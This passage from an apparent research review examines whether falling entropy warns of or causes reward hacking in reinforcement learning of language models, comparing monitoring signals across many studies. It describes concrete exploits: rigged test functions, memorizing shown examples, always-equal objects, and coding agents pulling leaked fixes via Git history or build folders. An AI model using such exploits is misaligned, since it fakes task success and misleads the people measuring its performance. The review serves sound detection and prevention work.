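Deng and colleagues have much more data on what affects the onset of hacking. They made 325 runs with 33 training recipes and labelled every response as correct, a hack or neither. Besides the rigged test function, they planted a second loophole that gave full reward to any code that passed the examples shown in the prompt, so a model could memorize those examples instead of solving the problem. For both loopholes, they defined onset as the point when at least half of the responses were hacks.

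A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, but sampling more responses per problem brought onset forward. If 1% of responses are hacks, a group of 16 responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. GRPO then gives a rare success a large advantage. In He and colleagues' sound runs, the number of responses per group had little effect on entropy. The models and tasks were different, but this suggests that a training setting can bring hacking forward without changing the entropy curve much.

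The order of the problems also mattered, and hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late and yield few correct responses to compete with the hacks. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that models return to hacking when legitimate solutions rarely earn reward.

To predict when hacking will begin without running the full training, Deng and colleagues built the simulator that gives *SimHack* its name. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. It repeatedly draws simulated responses and uses patterns learned from real runs to update the probabilities for that problem and for others. Its inputs are labelled responses and training settings. They don't include entropy, and Deng and colleagues report no entropy curves.

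The simulator, fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. For one recipe, both methods had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the analysis recorded the final step as the onset for all of them. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five-run estimate.

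The simulator was less accurate at predicting unusually early onsets, which matter most for a warning. Its error at the 20th percentile was 0.079, only slightly lower than the 0.083 from five real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, these orderings delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones, and accuracy before onset was slightly higher. An engineer can therefore use such a forecast to change the training setup before training starts, when no entropy curve exists.

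The simulator can also estimate how much a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others. The three problems with the strongest effect all had responses that hard-coded answers or took crude shortcuts. With the memorization loophole, clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate. These few problems would have little effect on average entropy early on.

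### A signal 40 steps ahead of hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a signal that rose before hacking became common. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program, which a response could fool in three ways, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete test program, not used in the reward, measured true performance.

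A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and below 10% on the complete ones. Onset was the first checkpoint at which hacks made up at least 25% of responses for two evaluations in a row, and it came at about step 164.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of known hacks. Without revealing the test results, they asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the evaluator would accept it, and how it might exploit a gap in the tests. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, named after the paper's title, is the share of hacks for which all three answers received at least 4.

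This score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before onset. It also helped to predict later hacking among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of responses were hacks. After 20 more steps, the hacking rate was 37% for checkpoints with a high score and 5% for those with a low score.

The lead may be shorter than 40 steps in new runs, because Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe curves they had already measured. Events occurred in the same order with nearby thresholds, but that is a weaker test than fixing a threshold in advance and applying it to new runs.

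Comparing checkpoints with similar hacking rates is a sensible test, but it does not fully separate the score from training time. A checkpoint with a high score probably comes later in training than one with a low score, and so closer to onset. A count of training steps might therefore pass part of this test, as might entropy, which also tends to move in one direction during training.

A high score does not always mean that the model is about to hack. At about step 180, when hacks made up 40% of responses, Beigi and colleagues made a copy of the model and based its reward on the complete tests instead. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding even though the model now rarely hacked.

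Still, the high score did indicate a remaining risk. After the faulty reward was restored 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% in only 22 steps; it had taken 164 in the original run. The score seems to measure the model's ability to exploit the tests more than whether it currently does so.

Regular checks with the complete tests might have given an earlier warning. True performance peaked near step 100 and began to fall before the PRIME score passed its threshold. An engineer would have needed a few more measurements to distinguish that decline from noise, but no collection of known hacks.

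Entropy can be measured without complete tests or known hacks. But to match the PRIME score, an entropy alarm with a threshold fixed in advance would have to go off about 40 steps before hacks reach 25% of responses. It would also have to distinguish models that go on to hack from those that don't, when both are at the same training step and have the same current hacking rate.

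## Experiments on cause: whether low entropy makes exploitation more likely

Low entropy could contribute to reward hacking even if it is a poor early warning of it. If it made a model more likely to exploit a loophole, or less able to stop, engineers would have good reason to keep entropy high. An ideal experiment would change only a model's entropy and then train the model on a reward it can exploit. Existing experiments only approximate this.

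### Conservative starting points and hacking damage

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that low entropy makes exploitation more likely. They first trained Qwen3-14B on pairs of better and worse responses with direct preference optimization (DPO). They made three versions with different values of β, the parameter that sets how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting model, and then trained each by reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. The reward came from three smaller models trained on preference data to score responses. They measured true performance by the share of correct final answers.

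To measure damage, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values and subtracted relative accuracy from relative reward. They then summed this gap over the steps in the run where it was positive.

| β | Entropy before reinforcement learning (nats) | Change in entropy during it | Disagreement among reward models | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.81–0.82 | −0.004 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
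| 1.000 | 0.81–0.82 | near 0 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.81–0.82 | +0.0025 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers entropy, which narrows the range of responses the model writes. They propose that the reward models misjudge these responses and that training then exploits the errors. Their measurements hardly support this. Damage differed almost fivefold between versions whose entropies differed by about 0.01 nats, and the most damaged version gained entropy during reinforcement learning. Its responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than those of the least damaged version, although the paper's introduction describes them as falling where that data is sparse. Only the rise in disagreement fits the proposed explanation.

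The entropy formula also uses the wrong text. It averages over the tokens of the question, so it measures how predictable GSM8K questions are to the model, which may be only weakly related to how varied its answers are.

The paper backs the link between β and entropy with a proof. Its Proposition 5.1 states that entropy never increases as β rises. The proof starts from the policy that best balances a reward r against staying close to the reference model:

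π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

A larger β weakens the influence of the reward, much as a higher temperature flattens a distribution. The appendix derives that entropy never decreases as β rises. This is the opposite of the proposition, but the appendix presents it as confirmation.

The derivation also omits a term that matters whenever the reference model finds some responses likelier than others. With that term included, the result is

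dH/dβ = (1/β²) [Cov(ln π_ref, r) + Var(r)/β]

The variance is never negative, but the covariance can have either sign, so neither the proposition nor its reverse is true in general. Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1. If only A receives a reward of 1, raising β from 1.000 to 2.379 raises entropy from 0.17 to 0.25 nats. If only B receives it, the same change lowers entropy from 0.54 to 0.41 nats.

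The damage figures have problems too. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning accuracy had grown more than the learned reward relative to their starting values. It reached about −3 million in the run with the lowest β, probably because accuracy started at zero. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would count as roughly 3 million. Negative gaps add nothing to the damage, so this run may have scored well partly because its starting accuracy was so low.

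β also set the strength of the penalty for drifting during reinforcement learning, so the three versions differed in how they were trained as well as in where they started. With only one damage figure per version, the predicted order would come up by chance one time in six. The results show only that damage, on this questionable measure, varied a lot while measured entropy barely varied, which is not evidence that low entropy caused the damage.

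### Low entropy before training predicts stagnation

A better-controlled experiment varied how long a model learned from example solutions before reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version for 400 steps using GRPO with a group size of eight, rewarding programs that passed every unit test. The table gives averages over three seeds. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt.

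| Passes through the examples | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version that looked best before GRPO did worst during it. Aphale and Liu explain this by the variation in rewards within a group, since GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same. If the verifier accepts each response with probability p and a group has g responses, the expected variance of the rewards is

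p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

The chance that all g rewards in a group are the same is (1 − p)^g + p^g. For groups of eight, this exceeds one half once p falls below 8.3%. In the version with 5.8 passes, p had dropped to 2% by step 200, and about 85% of groups would then have produced no gradient. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with p between 35% and 41%. Its entropy also fell with longer fine-tuning, but all four versions improved slightly under GRPO.

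The formula contains p, not entropy. A group with no gradient does not itself change the model, so the formula can explain the failure to recover from 2% but not the fall from 18.7%. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimizer momentum and weight decay caused the fall.

They also propose a warning threshold for entropy of 0.18 nats before GRPO. They set it using one seed of the Qwen model, and in that seed it misses the version with 3.8 passes, which had the second-worst result. The threshold also can't be applied to ordinary training logs, because it is based only on entropy at the start of the response. They claim only that lower entropy means higher risk, not that the threshold applies to other models.

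The risk in Aphale and Liu's experiments is stagnation. In the worst run, pass@1 fell towards zero and the reward fell too, whereas in reward hacking the reward rises. Aphale and Liu did not look for exploits, so their results can't show that low entropy makes exploits more likely.

The same arithmetic does help to explain why lock-in lasts. After an engineer repairs the verifier, most groups of eight contain both outcomes only if honest correct solutions make up more than 8.3% of responses. Because this depends on the share of honest solutions, a model that has high entropy because it writes its exploit in thousands of different ways is just as locked in.

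Aphale and Liu tried to restore entropy by repeating the longest fine-tuning with label smoothing, which shifts some probability from the correct next token to the whole vocabulary. Entropy increased and pass@1 before GRPO rose to 60.0%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was 21.4%, the lowest in the study. They argue that the added randomness went to arbitrary tokens instead of plausible alternatives. They may be right, but the variance formula would not have predicted the failure, because an acceptance rate of 60% is far above their threshold. A penalty for drifting from the reference model also lowered the best pass@10 of the version with 5.8 passes, from 52.7% to 46.1%, in the one seed they tried.

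Two other comparisons of starting points do involve hacking. Khalifa and colleagues describe their 7-billion-parameter model as having collapsed onto one stereotyped hack. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone reached a peak hacking rate of about 60%, compared with 96% for the larger model. But the models differed in size, and only the larger one had seen examples of cheating before GRPO, so entropy may not explain the difference. It is also doubtful that the larger model had collapsed, because its hacking rate fell by 11 points when it sampled at random, and the rate would barely change in a model with nearly all its probability on one response.

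*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with hackable verifiers improved an agent on its training tasks but made it worse on other tasks, as one would expect from reward hacking. When the agent had first learned from more diverse examples, reinforcement learning improved its performance on other tasks too. The paper attributes this to capability, since an agent that can solve its tasks has less need for shortcuts. This agrees with Wu and Tang, whose models went back to rewriting tests when honest attempts earned too little reward. The explanation would hold regardless of the agent's entropy.

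### Rewards for being confident

In one family of methods, low entropy does cause hacking, because the reward pays for it. These methods do without a verifier and reward the model for being sure of itself. A simple version uses the negative of the average token entropy over a response of T tokens:

r(y) = −(1/T) Σ H_t

The model can raise this reward by learning the task, but also by writing nonsense with high confidence, in which case the entropy collapse is itself the exploit.

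Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with four rewards of this kind. In the worst run, which used the token-entropy reward and three passes over each batch of responses, accuracy on new problems peaked at 15.8% at step 20 and ended at 8.3%. Trajectory entropy, which the paper measures as the average negative log-probability per generated token, fell to about 0.007. Responses grew to about 8,174 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192. A run that used real unit tests as the reward, also with three passes, reached 17.7% accuracy at step 103 with a trajectory entropy of 0.66.

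The same rise and fall occurs in mathematics. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A reward for high total probability led the model to write very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product of probabilities. Rewards based on average entropy led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

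Majority voting and a reward called self-certainty are the most durable of the five. Majority voting rewards a response if its answer is the most common one in the group. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability, the model eventually always gives that answer. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy for one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2 and a wrong answer starts as the majority with 40% of the probability, it rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real updates move the policy in the same direction, but only part of the way each round.

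He, Zuo and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families. The base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner, Qwen by step 200 and Llama by step 40. The fine-tuned Qwen model did not collapse during the run. The researchers conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of the process and does not determine the outcome. The fine-tuned models were probably also better at the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, but it is evidence against the idea that high starting entropy protects a model.

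The amount of data mattered more. With 32 training problems, majority voting never led to collapse in three seeds, and with 512 it always did. Training on the small set did not cause collapse even when the majority answer to almost every problem was initially wrong. The model came to put high probability on a few wrong answers but changed little otherwise, so low entropy on the training problems did little harm.

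None of this applies to an external verifier. A unit test gives a program the same reward whether the model wrote it with high confidence or by a lucky guess. Entropy may fall as the model learns to pass the test, but the fall itself isn't rewarded, and exploits can vary as much as the test allows. An external verifier also keeps giving the same output the same reward as the model changes, while a confidence reward changes with the model and favors outputs to which it already assigns high probability.

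### Recovering from low entropy

Jin, Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a test of lock-in. They took models that had collapsed under a confidence reward and trained them for 40 more steps with real unit tests, which resembles repairing a verifier after the model has exploited it. GRPO from the original model reached 15.4%.

| Confidence reward used for the first 105 steps | Trajectory entropy at the switch | Accuracy with real tests |
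|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform distribution) | 0.14 | 12.0% |
| Probability disparity (lead of the top token) | 0.13 | 14.2% |
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 14.8% |
| Trajectory entropy | 0.08 | peak of 13.9%, then 12.9% |

The model with the lowest entropy did badly, and Jin, Zhao and colleagues conclude that extreme enough collapse prevents recovery. But three of the models had almost the same entropy, and one almost fully recovered while another did worst. Models that switched at step 50, before the worst of the collapse, mostly did better. So low entropy may make recovery harder, but it does not determine whether a model recovers, at least within 40 steps.

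In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) identifies a different cause of lock-in. Wang trained language models in ALFWorld, a text environment where an agent does household chores. Success earned 10 points, and a small bonus, worth at most 0.1 points over a whole episode, rewarded the agent for predicting what it would observe next. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no chores, and no intervention tested after this point reversed this.

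The cause was the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula. Early on, all the attempts in a group often fail, so the bonus is the main thing that differs between them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales these tiny differences up to the usual size of an advantage. A bonus ten times smaller shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally, so their ratio stays the same. Wang tried bonuses of three sizes, and the agents collapsed with each. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of runs without the bonus.

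Removing that one factor eliminated the failure, and the case for entropy lacks evidence of this kind. The experiment also led to a warning rule based on how much the bonus varies within groups. The rule flagged all three collapses held back for testing, 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

### Adding randomness to a hackable run

If low entropy caused hacking, raising entropy should delay or prevent it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, come closest to testing this. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences, and such models are easy to exploit. Some runs added an entropy bonus, and others added a penalty for drifting from the reference model. To detect over-optimization, they had GPT-4o-mini compare the summaries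 with human-written ones.

At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, every model trained with the entropy objective quickly over-optimized, regardless of bonus size. At 1 × 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never beat its starting point, while the drift penalty kept it stable at the highest rate. As far as these runs show, the bonus neither affected whether hacking occurred nor delayed it.

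The bonus, an estimate of token entropy, also moved in the unexpected direction, shrinking in stable runs and growing in over-optimized ones. A low-entropy alarm would have missed the hacking and might have flagged the healthy runs. Each setting had only one seed, and a bonus that rewards entropy could itself encourage the rise, so the pattern may not hold for other rewards.

A higher sampling temperature also adds randomness, and Jin, Zhao and colleagues tried it with their four confidence rewards. For each reward, the run at temperature 1.2 ended with accuracy 0.8 to 1.8 points lower than the run at temperature 0.8. The differences are small and come from single runs, but extra randomness clearly did not prevent the collapse. Looser clipping is harder to judge, because Park and colleagues showed that it can raise entropy under both random and true rewards, but neither kind of reward has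 a loophole to exploit.

More exploration could plausibly make hacking start earlier, because a model can't learn an exploit it never samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the biases with late onsets in their experiments took more exploration to find. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, sampling more responses per problem led to earlier onset. If a flatter distribution raised the probability of a rare exploit from 0.1% to 0.5% per response, the share of groups of sixteen responses that contain it would rise from 1.6% to 7.7%.

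The same numbers also support the opposite effect. After lock-in, the honest solution is the rare response, and raising its probability from 0.1% to 0.5% means almost five times as many groups contain one for a repaired verifier to reward. High entropy also has some theoretical support. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that a policy trained with an entropy bonus also does well under other reward functions, provided they don't give any action a much lower reward than the original does. An exploit that earns full marks from the verifier but deserves none may well fall outside that guarantee.

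An entropy bonus also does not favour honest solutions over exploits. Ignoring its adjustment for length, the bonus used by Çağatan and Akgün, like a bonus on effective entropy, favours whichever kind of fully rewarded response can be written in more ways. If the rest of the text can have 10 nats more entropy with an exploit than with a correct solution, the optimal policy produces exploits about 22,000 times as often as correct solutions. Bonuses on average token entropy have a less extreme effect, but too large a bonus can make the model write the kind of meaningless text that Jiang and colleagues saw, rather than honest solutions.

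The effect of added entropy may therefore depend on its timing. *Long-MDR* adds exploration only after a collapse, on the grounds that early pressure towards higher entropy can stop an agent from building on successful behaviours it has just discovered. In a hackable run, those behaviours include newly discovered exploits, so early pressure might also slow the agent's learning of an exploit.

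## Training runs in practice: how engineers read entropy and what it misses

The strongest practical case for using entropy as an alarm comes from Verma, who trained search and coding agents on one or a few GPUs and organized the handbook around the runs that failed. In the chapter on dashboards, Verma describes entropy as the most predictive of the tracked quantities and reports that most failing runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Verma suggests intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 nats for about ten consecutive steps.

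Two logged runs show the failure that this alarm is meant to catch. In the first version of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, and learning stalled as the responses in each group became more alike. The second run trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from GitHub projects. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in 30 steps, and the agent's outputs shrank to about four tokens. Almost every attempt failed the tests and received no reward.

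The floor would have given little warning in the faster run. If entropy fell in a straight line, it crossed 0.10 at about step 25 and met the ten-step condition at about step 35, after it had reached 0.03. On the same assumption, the alarm in the slower run would have come at about step 196 of 250. An engineer who watched the slope instead of the floor could have reacted sooner in both runs. Both agents had stopped exploring, but neither had found an exploit.

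### A different signature for reward hacking

Verma's catalogue of failures lists entropy collapse and reward hacking separately and gives different signs for each. Several entries use KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

| Failure | Entropy | Reward | Other signs | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | From about 0.4 to below 0.05 nats | Differences within groups vanish | Identical responses, KL spikes | 20–50 |
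| Advantage collapse | Not listed | Same for the whole group, average above zero | Gradients shrink sharply | 30–80 |
| Reward hacking by repetition | Not listed | Flat or rising | KL rises, text turns to nonsense, a separate judge's scores fall | 50–150 |
| Length bias | Not listed | Rising | Responses lengthen while correctness levels off | 100–200 |
| Drift from the reference model | Not listed | Rising | KL grows without limit, held-out accuracy falls | 100–300 |

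Entropy would probably fall during repetition hacking too, but Verma diagnoses the hacking from the gap between the reward and a separate measure of quality. A rising KL divergence isn't enough to diagnose it, since KL divergence also rises during entropy collapse.

An engineer using this table could easily mistake exploit lock-in for advantage collapse, because both involve uniform rewards. One of the fixes the table lists for advantage collapse is to filter out prompts that are too easy. That would remove the prompts on which the exploit works best, and the engineer might never learn why they looked easy.

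The handbook also describes a real case of reward hacking. The search agent's reward was a weighted sum of five terms: one for a correct answer, one for grounding the answer in retrieved text, and three penalties for excessive tool use, repeated searches and malformed commands. The other four terms counted whether or not the answer was correct, so the agent could increase its reward by looking diligent.

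| Step | Training score | Exact matches on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor |

Held-out accuracy revealed the problem, and Verma's timeline does not include entropy. The training score eventually collapsed when responses grew too long and were cut off, at least 300 steps after the agent had become less accurate. A warning 100 steps before the collapse would still have come about 200 steps too late. Doubling the maximum response length did not prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

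Verma made the repair by changing the reward rather than the entropy. He multiplied the other four terms by F/(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the correctness score from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one, so diligence no longer raises the reward unless the answer is at least partly correct.

Held-out accuracy gives a reliable warning only if the test is large enough. Verma puts the margin of error at about 16 percentage points for 36 questions and 4.4 points for 500. On the smaller test, nobody could have distinguished a seven-point fall from chance.

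A later version of the coding agent is less clear-cut. Verma added partial rewards for activity such as running commands and producing edits, to give the model something to learn from. The agent became more active without fixing more bugs, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Verma calls this reward hacking, but it does not meet the stricter definition of rising reward and falling performance, because the average reward was flat, at 0.196 early on and 0.181 at the end. Entropy fell from 0.508 to 0.296 nats, which is still nearly three times the alarm's floor, so the alarm would not have gone off.

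The floor also caused a false alarm. Verma stopped a run on a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token, because its entropy had fallen below the floor. After the run resumed, held-out accuracy kept rising, faster than in any comparison run. The handbook therefore advises against stopping a run on entropy alone. It recommends reading entropy together with held-out accuracy, the spread of rewards and the share of problems solved in several attempts. If entropy and held-out accuracy both fall, the run should stop, but the fall in accuracy would be reason enough.

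Verma also found that in four failed runs of the search agent, the number of search-and-read turns per episode became erratic about 15 steps before the reward dropped. Verma suggests a threshold of 1.5 times the usual number of turns, as a rule of thumb for these runs. These runs too were breakdowns, since the reward fell. Counting a behaviour might also catch some exploits, as counting cited features did in the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, but only if the exploit changes the behaviour being counted.

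### A rule that waits for reward to stall

The collapse rule in *Long-MDR*, which requires a plateau in reward as well as a fall in entropy, avoids some false alarms. Let H̄ be token entropy and ā the average score for correct answers, both smoothed over a window of w updates. The rule diagnoses collapse at update u if

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row, where δ_H and δ_a are thresholds that the engineer sets.

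The paper reports applying its rescue to a 9-billion-parameter research agent. Training restarted from the step-20 checkpoint with the entropy bonus raised to 0.005 and the learning rate cut from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Entropy eventually recovered, and the agent did better on validation questions than it had when training continued with the original settings. Because there was only one pair of runs and two settings changed at once, it is hard to say how much the extra entropy contributed, but the result fits the paper's claim that the agent had stopped exploring too soon.

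The rule behaves differently when the model has found an exploit. In *Long-MDR*, ā comes from a language model that compares each answer with the correct one. Suppose this judge wrongly gives full marks to answers written in a certain style, while honest answers average 0.40. In the invented run below, we check the rule every ten steps, with δ_H = 0.05 and δ_a = 0.02, and let a single check trigger it.

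| Step | Exploits | Judge's score | Entropy (nats) | Entropy condition met? | Score condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 10 | 2% | 0.41 | 0.49 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 | No | No |
| 30 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| 40 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.26 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.19 | No | Yes |

The rule classifies the whole fall in entropy as healthy convergence because its two conditions, a level score and falling entropy, never hold at the same time. By the time the score levels off, training has stalled and entropy has stopped falling too.

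If entropy instead kept falling, to 0.14 nats at step 60, the rule would trigger when exploits already made up 99% of responses. The rescue would then restore an earlier checkpoint, perhaps from step 20, when exploits already made up a quarter of responses. Even with a stronger entropy bonus, the judge would still score the exploit at 1.00 and honest work at 0.40 on average, so the agent would probably learn the exploit again.

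The rule might still catch some kinds of hacking. *Long-MDR* adds small bonuses and penalties to the reward, such as a penalty for repeating a search, but leaves them out of ā. An agent that raised its reward only through these terms would keep ā flat, so the rule would go off if entropy also fell. Verma's search agent exploited terms like these, but its correctness was falling, and the rule does not count a fall larger than δ_a as a plateau. An engineer with a trustworthy correctness score would do better to set an alarm for a drop in that score, regardless of entropy.

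### Failures with steady or rising entropy

A run can also go wrong while its entropy stays high. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks and found a failure they call template collapse, in which the agent's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the prompt.

Their analysis starts from a standard identity:

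H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt plus everything that has happened so far, and Z is the reasoning the model writes next. H(Z | X) measures how varied the reasoning is for a given prompt, and corresponds to sequence entropy. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much you can infer about the prompt from the reasoning.

Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the model chooses evenly among four texts for each one. The entropy for a given prompt, H(Z | X), is then ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If each prompt has its own four texts, there are 16 in all, so the overall entropy H(Z) is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, and the mutual information is 1.39 nats. If all four prompts share the same four texts, H(Z) is only 1.39 nats and the mutual information is zero. H(Z | X) is the same in both cases, so engineers can't tell from it whether the model responds to the prompt or ignores it.

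Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from the prompts and responses in a training batch. They calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every prompt in the batch, not only the one that produced it. One measure, retrieval accuracy, is the share of cases in which the true prompt makes the reasoning most probable. With 64 prompts, a model whose reasoning ignores the prompt would score about 1.6%. Another measure subtracts the log-probability averaged over all prompts from the log-probability under the true one:

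(1/T) [ln π(z | x) − ln (average of π(z | x′) over all prompts x′ in the batch)]

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning z. This difference is close to zero when the prompt hardly matters. Neither measure needs a second model or new responses.

Across training runs, the best of these measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Values this close to zero mainly suggest that entropy carries little information about performance, although Wang, Gui and colleagues conclude that it points in the wrong direction. The comparison may favour mutual information, because some of the runs used the paper's own filtering method, which raised both mutual information and performance.

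In *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper, mutual information also changed first. In a run without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy spiked, so an alarm for low entropy would have missed the decline.

The paper attributes template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards, which lets the entropy bonus and the penalty for drifting from the reference model dominate the updates. It proposes training only on prompts where rewards vary more. With PPO, a standard algorithm, this filter raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. After a policy locks into an exploit, its attempts at the same prompt also earn equal rewards, so an entropy bonus could make the policy more random again, though the experiments did not test this.

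Template collapse is a breakdown, because performance suffers and the agent gains nothing from it. Whether mutual information could also detect exploits probably depends on the exploit. A rigged test function that works on every problem could lower mutual information by making responses more alike across prompts. But one model that Egashira and colleagues trained ended up repeating its prompt over and over, which would make mutual information very high. The measures in *RAGEN-2* also cover the agent's reasoning but not its actions, so they could miss an exploit carried out in a command.

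*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* describes another breakdown, in which entropy surges, subsides and surges again. Entropy first falls as usual, while the agent learns to write valid commands. The network then represents correct and incorrect attempts very similarly, so when training makes an incorrect attempt less likely, it also makes similar correct ones less likely. Those correct attempts were among the model's most probable responses, so entropy rises, as the covariance formula predicts. As the attempts become more varied, they interfere with each other less. Training can then reinforce the correct ones again, until they grow so similar that the cycle repeats.

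Text quality suffers during the surges. In the paper's samples of 1,024 responses at each of several checkpoints, repeated sentences were more common when entropy was high. Shopping agents also more often chose product attributes that did not appear on the web page. Such habits can persist and build up over later cycles. The stalled or falling reward points to a breakdown, though someone who reads only a few responses could mistake it for cheating. Adding a training term that keeps correct and incorrect attempts apart raised one Llama model's success rate from 0% to 79.69%.

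In search agents, entropy can rise and then collapse within a single failure. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, rewarded agents for the overlap between their answers and the correct ones. Under standard GRPO, entropy climbed as the text turned into a mixture of letters and symbols, then dropped as the text ended in endless repetition. A low-entropy alarm would have gone off only after the text was garbled.

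They propose that an excess of negative advantages causes the collapse. Penalizing well-written searches that end in a wrong answer pushes the model away from coherent language, and there are too few successes to offset this. When they rebalanced the positive and negative advantages at the final answer and made other corrections, none of their three models collapsed. This is consistent with *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, where penalties on failed attempts also start the rise in entropy.

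Wu, Xie and colleagues use the reward to date collapse. The reward must first reach 98% of its peak, then stay below 80% of the peak for five steps. By this measure, in runs of 205 steps, standard GRPO collapsed at step 58 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and at step 40 with a smaller Llama model. The definition works well for a breakdown, but a successful exploit would never meet it because the reward would stay high.

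### How developers found exploits in real runs

Several developers have described exploits that their coding agents found. These agents work inside a copy of a software project, where they can read files and run commands. In a common exploit, the agent finds the official fix instead of working one out.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) traces one such exploit to a fault in SWE-bench. The project copies still contained future versions in the history kept by Git, a version-control program, so a model could look up the change that fixed the bug. To measure how often this happened, the developers trained Qwen3-32B in the faulty environments and counted commands that suggested cheating, such as "git log --all". They then removed the future versions from their own training environments and checked repeatedly that their model was not cheating. The report comes close to providing an onset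 curve for the exploit, though one based on a count of commands.

The agents in *Maco-RL* (2026) found leaked solutions in several ways. On a task from the Django web framework, one agent used a Git command to display the fix and then edited the function to match. Another copied a finished version from a folder of build files, and a third recovered the code from a parallel source folder. The developers found these cases in records of the agents' actions. They deleted the leaked material and protected the test files so that agents could not change their scores by editing the tests.

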